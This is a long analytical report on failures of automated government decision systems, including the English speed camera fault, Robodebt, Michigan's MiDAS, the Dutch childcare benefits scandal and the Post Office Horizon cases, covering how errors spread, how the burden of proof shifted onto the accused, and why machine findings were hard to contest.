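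National Highways, the state-owned company that runs these roads, disclosed the problem on 15 December 2025 in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly*. It had identified about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, out of more than 6 million. Some of those led to no enforcement, so the number of people penalised was smaller.

The error rate was about 0.04%, which helps explain why the fault lasted so long. A random sample of 300 activations would have contained no errors 88% of the time, and an auditor would have needed nearly 6,800 to be 95% sure of including one. To recognise the error, the auditor would also have had to check the sign's records as well as the camera's. A targeted test would have taken much less work, because the fault could occur only around the time a limit changed. Engineers could have changed the sign repeatedly and watched what the camera did.

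*Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, Lightwood's ministerial statement to Parliament, reports that National Highways told the Department for Transport on 10 September 2025 about an anomaly on the M5, after a challenge to a speeding offence. Ministers learned on 13 October that the problem was national. Four days later, National Highways had its supplier stop sending data from the cameras to the police.

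National Highways could have acted sooner. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026), a highly critical blog post, quotes the official review's finding that National Highways first heard of an issue in January 2025. The review attributes the delay partly to wrong assumptions about the cause and scale, "voices not heard" and a lack of urgency. If the wrong activations occurred at an even rate, about 400 more happened between January and the October pause. The review identified ten missed opportunities, so it does not seem lenient, although the reviewer, Tracey Westall, was a non-executive director of the Department for Transport, according to the department's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue*.

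### Limiting the spread

Agencies cannot prevent every shared error, but they can limit how many people each one affects. The number of wrong decisions made before an error is discovered is roughly the number of decisions per week, times the share that are wrong, times the number of weeks before anyone notices. If one decision in ten is wrong, a system that makes 20,000 decisions a week makes 2,000 wrong ones each week until someone notices. At Human Services' earlier pace of about 385 reviews a week, the figure would be about 40.

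A small trial is the obvious first step, but Robodebt kept using averaging after its 2015 trial. The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) summarises the Commonwealth Ombudsman's criticism that testing was inadequate and that the department used averaging despite knowing its risks. A useful trial would have obtained payslips for everyone involved and compared the debts calculated from them with the averaged ones. Amato's records took two weeks to obtain, so this was feasible for a few hundred people. A trial should also deliberately include rare situations, such as a speed limit that changes as a car approaches, because a small random group may contain none.

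After launch, officials could also decide a random sample of cases themselves, using the statute and the original evidence without seeing the computer's answer. For a system sending 20,000 letters a week, a 1% sample would mean 200 manual decisions a week, about half as many reviews as Human Services handled before automation. This would be expensive, but the expense would be small compared with the predicted savings of about $1 billion. The money would be wasted if the officials used the same business rules as the software.

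A limit on daily or weekly volume gives these checks time to work. An agency might begin with 500 letters a week and raise the number only after people in the first batches have had time to respond and somebody has examined their answers. Genuine debts would take longer to collect. That seems tolerable for debts that are already several years old, but a similar limit on software that grants benefits would leave people waiting for money they need. Volume limits also do little against rare errors. National Highways' cameras produced fewer than two wrong activations a day across 154 devices, so a cap would hardly have helped anyone notice sooner.

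Complaints can reveal an error that no planned test covers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman received 331 complaints about Robodebt's online system between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. That is a tiny share of the letters sent, since the system could produce 200,000 in ten weeks at full speed. An alarm based on the percentage of people who complain would probably not have gone off. It makes more sense to sort complaints by cause and investigate when several unrelated people report the same thing. Many victims never complain, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of a problem's size, but three people whose payslips contradict the same calculation are strong evidence that the problem exists.

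Staff notice patterns too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended better ways for frontline workers to report problems, and a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues. It also asked the government to consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. An outside body could ask every agency about a fault found in one, as CMS did with the states.

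These warnings are useless if nobody has to act on them. In the Medicaid case, CMS required the 30 states to pause removals of affected people for missing paperwork unless the states could ensure that no eligible person would lose coverage. A state that was unsure whether its software was safe therefore had to stop using it for those removals and bear the risk of delay.

Robodebt shows that a pause is not enough. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to improve recipients' experience of it, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, but later restarted it with the averaging still in place. A duty to stop should therefore require evidence, before restarting, that someone has identified and corrected the cause. CMS took a step towards this. States had until the end of 2024 to submit a document on their compliance with the renewal rules, according to *Unwinding Watch*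 by CBPP, an American policy research institute.

Stopping can also harm people, which makes the cameras a difficult case. Ministers kept the October 2025 pause quiet for two months because they feared that drivers would speed if they knew about it. *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) reports that a replacement check on the data was still not in place a year later. Extra patrols and mobile cameras could cover part of the gap. An agency that plans such substitutes before launch will find it easier to stop when it has to.

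### Are consistent errors easier to reverse?

Defenders of automation can reply that a consistent error is easier to correct than a thousand different ones, and they are partly right. When a program applies a rule wrongly, one search can list everyone affected and one correction can repair all the decisions, whereas if 50 officials have misread the rule, somebody has to find out which 50 and reopen their files. National Highways could count the wrong activations by comparing sign and camera records back to 2021, which would have been impossible if officers had misread a sign by eye.

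The advantage begins only after someone has identified the error, and consistency can delay that by hiding the disagreements that would arouse suspicion. Correcting decisions in bulk also requires records that contain the right answer. The Medicaid case comes closest to the ideal because the states already held data showing that particular children qualified. They could restore coverage without asking families to prove anything, although this could not undo the medical appointments children had missed.

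Robodebt's records showed which debts relied on averaging, but not what each person had earned in each fortnight. The government could therefore cancel the debts and refund the money in bulk, but it could not replace them with correct ones. As a result, some people who did owe money were refunded too. Bulk refunds were still the right choice, because the alternative was to investigate hundreds of thousands of people again.

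The English police went further and cancelled all pending prosecutions from the affected cameras, whether or not the fault had played any part. More than 36,000 drivers had their speed awareness courses cancelled. Even if all 2,650 known errors had been among those cases, the fault would have affected fewer than one in ten of the cancelled courses. Many drivers who had been speeding presumably escaped a penalty.

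The broad cancellation looks wiser in hindsight. In November 2026, a minister told Parliament that testing had found a possible second fault from the same 2019 upgrade. The Home Office revoked the camera system's type approval, its official certification for enforcement. *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026) reports that the revocation in effect made the cameras unusable for catching speeding drivers. If the police had cancelled only the cases linked to the first fault, they might have had to start again.

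Even small systems can require large reversals. Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, reports that faults in two fixed cameras in Ireland invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences. The authorities had to remove penalty points and deal with hundreds of thousands of euros in invalid fines.

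## How did the accused come to carry the burden of proof?

In several schemes, the agency treated the computer's figure as correct until the accused person disproved it. Few of the laws involved required people to prove their innocence, and the burden came mostly from forms, deadlines and default rules that officials wrote. By contrast, the American states that had wrongly cut off children's Medicaid could restore it from their own records, without asking families to prove anything.

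### Two burdens

The legal burden of proof is the duty to establish a fact or lose on it. The burden of producing evidence is the practical need to offer evidence on a point, and it can fall on someone who does not carry the legal burden. Suppose a café sues a former employee for taking $900 from the till, and produces a rota showing that the employee was alone in the shop that day. Saying nothing would now be unwise, so the employee produces a receipt from a dentist across town. If the judge still cannot decide what happened, the café loses because it has the legal burden.

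The burden of producing evidence normally moves back and forth like this. The legal burden matters when the evidence runs out. If an agency wins every case in which evidence is missing, it has reversed the legal burden in practice, even if the statute places that burden on the agency. Automated systems typically do this in five steps.

1. A program finds a mismatch between two records, such as a tax record and a benefit claim.
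2. The agency asks the person to explain it by a deadline.
3. The person does not reply, or replies without the right papers.
4. The agency adopts its own figure.
5. The figure becomes a debt, which the agency can often take from wages or tax refunds without going to court.

A mismatch is a good reason to ask a question, so the process is mostly sound until the fourth step, where the lack of an answer substitutes for evidence.

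Silence is evidence of a violation only if people who broke the rule are more likely to stay silent than people who complied. Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 people, half of whom owe money. If every letter arrives, perhaps 60% of the debtors and 20% of the others will ignore it. Then 300 of the 400 silent people, or 75%, owe money. Now suppose only a quarter of the letters reach the right person. Most of the silent people never received the letter, and the share of them who owe money falls to 53%, barely above the 50% in the whole group.

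### The letters to Deanna Amato

Amato never received the letters, so her silence had no value as evidence. The Commonwealth of Australia agreed with her lawyers that she had moved out of her address in Northcote, Victoria, in October 2014, a few months after her benefits ended. She did not have to report the move because Centrelink was no longer paying her.

The department sent its first letter to Northcote by registered post on 19 September 2017, and the post office reported delivery two days later. A second registered letter, dated 6 October, came back within four days. The department then sent a third letter to the same address by ordinary post. The returned letter did not stop the process because, under the department's procedure, confirmed delivery of the first was enough.

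On 27 February 2018 a compliance officer calculated a provisional debt at about 8.21 am, telephoned Amato three minutes later and left a message. The department called again at 10.49 the next morning and left another message. At 11.42, less than an hour later, an officer decided to use the averaged tax data. Amato had about 27 hours from the first message to explain income she had earned almost six years earlier. The department also charged her the penalty it applied to people who had not supplied information about their earnings.

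Letters about the debt, the interest and the seizure of her tax refund went to Northcote too. On 3 September 2018 the government took her entire refund of $1,709.87. Ten days later she updated her address online, but the department did not resend the letters or contact her. She heard about the debt from her accountant in January 2019, and in April she agreed to pay off the rest in instalments, although she owed almost nothing.

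The first letter gave the employment dates and earnings, and warned that the department might apply the tax office's figures to her record. A recipient would have understood the allegation but might no longer have had the payslips needed to answer it.

### Missing papers and missing journeys

Dutch parents needed a written agreement with the provider, timesheets and bank statements. Under the all-or-nothing reading, a gap in any of these could cost them the whole allowance, just as failing to respond could. Agreements and timesheets also involve the childminder, so a parent could suffer for the childminder's mistake.

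Parents could supply missing evidence only if they knew what was missing. The 2020 inquiry by the House of Representatives called the information that the tax authority provided "extremely limited". It also criticised how the government compiled its files for court cases. Officials had supplied information with a particular legal or political outcome in mind, so some of it was late, incomplete or never provided. Parents who appealed might therefore have had to answer a case without seeing all the relevant information.

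In 2025 the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), tried to find people who had moved abroad but were still claiming child benefit. It compared claims with Home Office travel records and stopped payments to about 23,500 families who appeared to have left the country and not come back. But the travel records were incomplete. Many people in Northern Ireland fly home through Dublin and then cross a land border without a passport check, so the records could make an ordinary holiday look like emigration.

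HMRC stopped the payments before asking families to show that they still lived in the UK. Its own payroll records could have shown that many of the parents were still working there. After press reports about the errors, it apologised and said it would check payroll data before stopping payments.

### Fraud by default in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency went further, because its software treated a failure to reply as proof of dishonesty as well as debt. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began deciding claims in October 2013. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes the financial pressure behind the system. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor found that it had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

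*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the system worked. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claim and the wages an employer had reported, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic contact and 14 if they used paper. If they missed the deadline, the software recorded that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency.

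Claimants who replied could still be found to have committed intentional fraud, because certain multiple-choice answers produced that finding even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. The program could not assess intent. The agency wrote these rules itself, as "logic trees", and a contractor coded them. The agency had therefore encoded the law wrongly, rather than the software having a bug, and staff who decided cases by hand used the same logic trees.

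The questionnaire referred to "a question of eligibility and/or qualification" but did not state what the agency suspected. An older version had given facts about the allegation and warned that not replying would lead to a finding of fraud, but the new one left out both. According to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the claimants also alleged that many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used.

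CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because it seemed too harsh on claimants. The firm also suggested offering fewer answers that led to an innocent finding. The agency did not follow the firm's more protective advice, such as telling claimants how much they might owe. CSG also wanted an examiner to review the computer's recommendations. Even this safer design would have discouraged staff from overruling the computer, because any examiner who disagreed with it would have needed a manager's approval.

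CSG also developed the agency's policy of income spreading, used when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. The employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, this is $500 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden $4,000 of earnings while out of work. Robodebt used the same arithmetic over longer periods. It added a penalty of about 10% in Amato's case, while Michigan's penalties for fraud were two to four times the overpayment.

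Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead claimant in the federal case, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. Two of the notices of such findings had the same title and form number but different contents. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the agency did not mention in the notices that it could accept a late appeal for good cause. After that, the system issued payment demands and intercepted tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished wages.

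Some claimants were partly at fault. The logs show 22 visits to Cahoo's online account between the questionnaire and the finding of fraud, and she admitted periodically deleting the agency's emails. Kristen Mendyk, another claimant, agreed that she had reported the wrong wages but maintained that it was a mistake. The agency had sent the notices to her old address and charged her $9,355 for benefits plus $22,702 in penalties. She later admitted fraud in a court settlement with the agency and agreed to pay $6,793.70.

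### How often was MiDAS wrong?

The best-known figure for MiDAS's error rate is 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported after the state had checked some of the 53,633 fraud cases the system flagged. The state checked 22,427 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).

A wider review produced somewhat lower figures. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 findings of fraud that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. Human involvement was associated with far fewer errors, but wrongly accusing people of fraud 44% of the time is still a very poor result.

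A reversal did not necessarily mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most of these cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. If so, the computer had correctly identified many of the debts. That is a weak defence, because a finding of fraud could multiply what a person owed by five.

Its own earlier figures also cast some doubt on that claim. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter. Without weekly wage figures, it could not know whether these people had been overpaid at all.

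By then the US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers often did not do. Under the original rules, a missing wage record could lead to a finding of fraud, but in 2017 it cleared the claimant. Some people who really had hidden earnings presumably benefited.

### The lawsuits over MiDAS

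The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. To settle one early lawsuit, it agreed to suspend collection of debts from the automated system and to review the findings. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) adds that the agency would keep delaying collection while an appeal was pending. The state later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified.

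In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested within the deadline, but the agency took his tax refund the following June without waiting for the outcome. In September it declared its findings void and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people could seek damages from the state for violations of due process, which includes the right to notice and a hearing before losing property. Two of the three dissenters argued that only the legislature could create such a remedy.

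That October the state agreed to pay $20 million, and the court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr puts the class at about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused. The class was small partly because claimants had to act within six months of losing their property. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) notes that a 2019 court decision reduced the number eligible.

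The federal case went less well for claimants. In March 2021 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the questionnaires gave inadequate notice, because people could not sensibly answer an allegation that nobody had explained. But in June 2023 an appeals court ruled that the two remaining agency supervisors were immune from the lawsuit, without deciding whether the questionnaires were lawful.

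In Michigan, a claimant who did nothing lost automatically, whereas in a court case the accuser normally has to present evidence before the other side risks losing. The best defence of the agency's procedure is in the appeals court's opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published on FindLaw. None of the four remaining claimants had lost a benefit they were currently receiving, and collection began months or years after the finding. In the meantime they could ask the agency to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and the state courts, but they had to start that process themselves.

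### The presumption that computers work

The prosecution bears the legal burden of proof in criminal courts, but a rule about evidence can still leave the accused with an almost impossible task. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer records from English criminal trials unless the prosecution could show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted the rule removed because prosecutions might fail merely for not meeting its technical requirements. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the rule ended in 2000.

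The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Formally, this affects only the burden of producing evidence. Defendants do not have to prove their innocence, but they need some sign that the computer was faulty.

The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, showed false shortfalls at branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. They could see the totals were wrong, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the technical records that might have explained why. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence. In the previous 11 years there had been 90 convictions, most of them after Horizon came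 into use. Parliament quashed convictions in bulk in May 2024.

The presumption was only part of the cause. The Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had also failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. Defendants needed that information to challenge the presumption.

In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the rule. BCS, the British professional body for computing, called the presumption increasingly unfit, according to Computer Weekly. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a submission by academics, proposes that the prosecution should carry the burden and that courts should examine complex probabilistic systems more closely than regulated devices that follow fixed rules. This proposal seems better than restoring section 69, which required proof even for simple and reliable machines. The judge in the main Horizon lawsuit has warned that there is no simple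 replacement.

Reform has been slow. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* described the presumption as still in force after the consultation. In 2026, after the government that launched the consultation had left office, the official website still listed it only as a closed call for evidence, which suggests that ministers had not published a decision.

### When is it fair to ask the accused for proof?

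There is a good case for asking the individual to produce evidence. People usually know when they worked, and they may have the payslips to show it. If the agency lost whenever evidence was missing, dishonest claimants could benefit by throwing their payslips away. Tax law often puts the legal burden of proof on the individual. Under section 14ZZO of Australia's Taxation Administration Act 1953, for example, a taxpayer who challenges an assessment in court must prove that it is excessive.

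But Parliament chose that rule openly, and Australian taxpayers generally know they have to keep records for five years. Tax law also gives more protection to people accused of dishonesty. Section 7454 of the US Internal Revenue Code leaves the burden of proving fraud with the government, even though taxpayers carry the burden on most other points. Michigan did the opposite by inferring fraud from an unanswered form.

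Individuals also hold less of the evidence than this argument assumes. Amato's employer and bank had the records that settled her case, and they supplied them within two weeks once the department used its power to demand them. HMRC already had payroll data, and the Post Office could ask Fujitsu for Horizon's records. Employers often ignored requests from Michigan's agency, but they are unlikely to respond better to a worker they have laid off.

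The age of a claim matters because the agency chooses when to raise it. An agency that waits six years and then penalises people for lost payslips benefits from its own delay. By February 2018, even a taxpayer could generally have thrown away records from 2011–12. MiDAS examined claims going back to 2007, and according to a 2014 CSG report quoted by GovTech, the source documents for the older cases were often no longer available.

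The agencies' best objection to requesting records from employers is the cost. If writing to an employer for each of Robodebt's 866,857 planned reviews had taken $50 of staff time, the total would have been about $43 million, or roughly 4% of the predicted savings. Employers would have had costs as well. The larger difficulty was that accurate records would have eliminated many of the debts, so much of the predicted saving depended on not requesting them.

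The schemes also differed in how far lawmakers had authorised the shift. Dutch law required parents to supply information on request, but the Australian statute did not allow officials to presume a debt when someone failed to respond.

In Michigan, the US Department of Labor told the agency in September 2015 that every finding of fraud required a complete investigation and a chance for the accused to rebut the allegation. The agency replied that it could find no regulation limiting automation in this way. But Stephen Geskey, the lawyer who drafted that reply, later testified that he had repeatedly advised against the logic trees because a finding of fraud required substantial evidence.

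An agency could ask the individual first without treating silence as proof. If the person didn't answer, the agency would have to confirm their address and use its own powers to obtain the records. If it still had only an average, it would drop the case. It would fail to recover some genuine debts, mostly old or small ones. If the person had clearly received the request and was the only one with recent records, the agency could reasonably draw a conclusion from their silence about the amount owed, but it would still need separate evidence to allege fraud.

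## Why was it so hard to contest a machine's finding?

Even someone with good evidence against a machine's finding has to learn that the finding exists, find out how the agency made it, obtain the data and rules behind it, pay for the challenge, and cope with debt collection in the meantime. People affected by Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal met obstacles at every stage. Those who overcame them often won only their own case, and the agency kept treating everyone else the same way.

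### Finding out about the decision

The debt against Deanna Amato existed for almost eleven months before she heard of it. She logged in to the government's online portal in September 2018, but the Commonwealth of Australia agreed that none of its letters were available there.

She first received a breakdown of the calculation in March 2019, after she phoned to ask about the debt. These breakdowns listed, for each fortnight, what Centrelink had paid, what income the person had declared and what income the department had used instead. An attentive reader might have noticed the same $949.05 in every fortnight, but would also have needed to know the Social Security Act to see that officials had no right to use that figure.

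Under the department's manual, callers who were still dissatisfied could get a full explanation and then a quality check by an expert, but the check in Amato's case left the averaging in place.

An accurate explanation can leave a person no better able to object. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who is told she was refused because her debts are too high for her income. She understands the reason but cannot check whether the lender calculated the ratio correctly, or whether correcting a disputed debt would change the result. Stewart argues that laws on automated decisions focus on giving reasons and neglect access to evidence.

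### Getting hold of the file

Dutch parents had trouble obtaining even their own case files. In late 2019, some who had asked for them received page after page that officials had blacked out. The government could lawfully withhold officials' "personal policy views", but the 2020 inquiry by the House of Representatives found that it regularly applied this exception too broadly.

Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, describes how ministers also routinely used the exception to refuse requests for information from members of parliament, which made it almost impossible to trace who had decided what. For a long time, parliament had incomplete information about the use of second nationality as a sign of fraud risk. Even the inquiry committee, which could question witnesses under oath, received some material late or incomplete.

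Some documents were missing because of disorder rather than concealment. The inquiry found substandard information management in every ministry it examined and feared that the problem was persistent. A parent could not tell whether someone had withheld a missing document or nobody could find it.

### Does access to evidence decide cases?

Stewart tried to measure how much evidence matters, using 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. The disputes came from 19 countries and covered employment, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, public benefits, credit and online platforms. Stewart found them through legal databases, regulators' enforcement records, journalism and advocacy groups' lists, and included only cases that involved a formal challenge.

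For each case, Stewart recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained. Challengers had full access if they obtained the input data, the results and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to test it. They had partial access if they had the results or could infer patterns from overall figures. Stewart counted a case as a success if it ended in a favourable judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding against the defendant or a settlement of at least $50,000.

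| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The other 48 cases were still in progress. Stewart also graded the explanations organisations had given and found that they made almost no difference to whether a challenge succeeded. About 94% of challengers with evidence succeeded, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none at all. Four challengers received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

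The gap between 9% and more than 90% does not show that giving people evidence would make them win. Lawyers tend to refuse cases they cannot prove, so many disputes never reached the sample. Judges may also be more likely to order disclosure in strong cases, so the merits could explain both the access and the victory. Stewart acknowledges these problems and claims only to show where challenges fail.

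The coding creates further problems. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, and no access if their claims stayed general. Vague claims are more likely to lose anyway, so this rule itself creates part of the measured link between access and success. A case's failure can also explain why the challengers got no evidence. Three of the failures without evidence were claims by Uber or Lyft drivers that arbitration agreements kept out of court. Those drivers got no evidence because their cases ended early.

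All six failures with full access were claims against online platforms. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and concludes that evidence is necessary but not sufficient. The conclusion is sensible, but these cases support it poorly. At least two of them, *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, ended before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, so "full access" seems to overstate what they had.

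One researcher did all the coding. When 50 cases were recoded two weeks later, the answer on access was the same in 47, which shows that the coding was consistent but not that the approach was sound. The number of resolved cases without access is 11 in one table and 13 in others. Three cases that Stewart discusses as failures despite evidence appear in the case list as having no evidence.

The study treats each scandal as a single case, which is its most serious limitation for understanding Robodebt and the Dutch affair. Each counts as one success with full access because of how it ended. Before that, thousands of Dutch parents lost, and hundreds of thousands of Australians never challenged their debts at all. Counting individual attempts would have shown a much lower success rate.

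### Paying for a challenge

Money affects who gets evidence. In Stewart's sample, government agencies obtained at least some evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, while private lawyers and people representing themselves did so in 23 of 32.

An Australian who disputed a Robodebt could ask Centrelink for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal without paying a fee. Many could do this without a lawyer if they had payslips. It was much harder to argue that averaging itself was unlawful, and most people could not afford to seek a court ruling that it was.

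The small size of each debt also made it harder to contest. The average unlawful debt was about $4,070. If a lawyer had charged $10,000 to take the argument to court, a person with a debt that size would have lost money even by winning, unless the court made the government pay the costs. But the same argument applied to about $1.76 billion of debts, so testing it in court was worth a great deal to the public. Someone with a broader aim than recovering one small debt had to pay for the case.

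Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, did this for Amato. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government take such work into account when it next reviewed funding for legal aid and community legal centres.

### Collection during the dispute

The government could collect without waiting for a challenge. The agreed facts in Amato describe how it took tax refunds from people who no longer received benefits.

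1. The department picked out former recipients who owed $20 or more and had no payment arrangement. It considered a debt due once 28 days had passed since it sent a notice.
2. It posted a warning to the person's last known address.
3. An automated process matched these people with the tax office's records and flagged them.
4. When a flagged person lodged a tax return and was due a refund, the tax office alerted the department.
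5. The department's system checked for eligible debts and automatically sent back the amount to seize.
6. The tax office took that amount or the whole refund, whichever was smaller.

Nobody had to check that the person knew about the debt, and people who did not respond remained eligible for seizure because they had made no payment arrangement.

The department dated its notice to Amato Friday 31 August 2018 and took her refund the following Monday. Even if the notice had gone to the right address, she would have had almost no time to object. By April 2019 the department was asking her for another $1,116.71, including about $72 in interest. That August, almost a year after the seizure and only after she had sued, the government returned the refund and the $60 she had paid in instalments.

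A finding is harder to contest when the agency seizes the money first. Someone who has not paid can refuse and wait for the agency to prove its case, but someone whose refund the agency has already taken must spend time and perhaps money to get it back. People may reasonably give up, which makes the agency's findings look more reliable than they are.

Bouwmeester notes that the Dutch tax authority sometimes took several years to deal with parents' objections. It also made it harder for them to apply for the childcare allowance again. A parent with a valid objection about a past year could therefore still be without the allowance in the current year.

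### Why individual wins changed so little

Some Australians did win their appeals. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, including the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not by itself establish a debt, but averaging continued until late 2019.

The tribunal's first level heard social security cases in private and did not publish its decisions, so people with identical debts, journalists and legal aid lawyers could not find rulings that would have helped. Cases appealed to the second level normally became public. But people who had won had no reason to appeal, and the department chose not to appeal its losses, though it had reason to.

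A tribunal ruling replaced the department's decision in one case but, unlike a court judgment, could not set a precedent that bound the department in others. Officials could therefore accept the ruling, cancel that person's debt and use the same method on the next person. The tribunal's powers did not make this unlawful, but it left the same error in other people's cases after the tribunal had identified it.

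The government also conceded individual cases once they reached court. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, brought an earlier case with Victoria Legal Aid in 2019, and the department dropped her debt before a judge could rule on the method. It later reduced Amato's debt to $1.48 and waived it, and the court made orders only because her lawyers continued the case.

An agency should cancel a debt when it finds a mistake, so these concessions were not improper in themselves. But they also suited the government, because dropping an average debt cost about $4,070, while an adverse judgment threatened $1.76 billion. Even a 1% chance of such a judgment meant an expected loss of more than $17 million. An agency that thinks only about money will therefore settle nearly every strong challenge and fight the weak ones.

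Dutch parents faced a different obstacle in the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which backed the tax authority against more lenient lower courts. Its president admitted in 2021 that the judges had gone along with the failures of the legislature and the government for too long.

### Technological due process and grey holes

The American legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron described the underlying problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008), years before Robodebt. Under American law, the public can traditionally comment when an agency makes a general rule, and a person gets notice and a hearing when the agency decides their individual case. A programmer who misstates a rule in a benefits system has in effect made a new general rule without consulting the public. The people it harms can challenge it only one at a time, in hearings designed to settle individual facts.

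Citron's main example was a Colorado benefits system in which programmers had embedded more than 900 incorrect rules. She proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that officials who rely on a computer's answer at a hearing explain why. She also wanted agencies to test their systems and publish the source code.

American courts decide how much procedure someone deserves partly by weighing its expense against the mistakes it would prevent. She argues that this test can justify expert evidence on a computer program even in a dispute over one small benefit, because if the evidence exposes a fault that affects thousands of people, the cost per person is tiny. In Robodebt, a $50,000 expert report would have cost about 12 cents for each person with an unlawful debt.

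Georgia van Toorn and Terry Carney, the former tribunal member, adapt the term "algorithmic grey holes" from legal theory, where a black hole has no legal controls and a grey hole has controls that exist on paper but restrain the government very little. The idea fits Robodebt well. Recipients had a right to reasons, internal review and a free tribunal. A list of those rights would have suggested a well-supervised system, but averaging continued for over four years despite them.

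### What parliaments and courts could do

Unlike an individual complainant, legislators and judges can change a rule for everyone. Bouwmeester examined how well they did this in the Dutch case, using laws, debates, inquiry reports and earlier scholarship. Persistent members of parliament helped to expose the scandal, the 2020 inquiry established much of its extent, and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. The Council of State had ended the all-or-nothing reading of the law in October 2019, when it reversed its position.

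But parliament had also helped create the problem. After the Bulgarian fraud of 2013, the government proposed tougher penalties and checks. The Council of State, in its advisory role, warned that the changes would weaken claimants' legal certainty and access to justice, and that the bill was moving too fast for careful examination. A state secretary told members that strict rules might hurt innocent people, but most members still asked for stricter ones. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously within six months of the debate on the fraud.

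Later warnings had little effect either. The National Ombudsman reported on the harm done by debt recovery in 2013, on the need to consider individual circumstances in 2015 and on ruined families in 2017, but for a long time only a few members of parliament took up the issue. These reports were public, so withheld documents cannot explain the lack of response. Bouwmeester's study is exploratory and does not establish why the controls failed, though political pressure to be tough on fraud seems to be a large part of the reason.

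A court victory over one system may not last. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch program that combined data from several agencies to look for welfare fraud, violated the right to private life, and stopped its use. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* criticises the government for then pursuing a law that would allow algorithmic analysis of even larger pools of data.

### Which remedies would have helped?

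The Royal Commission recommended that agencies publish their business rules and tell people in plain language when they use automation. Publishing the rules takes little effort and might have exposed Robodebt early. But somebody has to read them and be willing to object, and hardly anyone did while the Dutch all-or-nothing rule was visible in public court rulings.

Source code can reveal errors that a written description leaves out. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the transparency foundation Civio the code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio had argued that BOSCO was refusing people entitled to the discount. Lower courts had rejected the request, citing intellectual property and security. The Supreme Court held that these interests did not justify complete secrecy, and that outside scrutiny could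 even make the program more secure.

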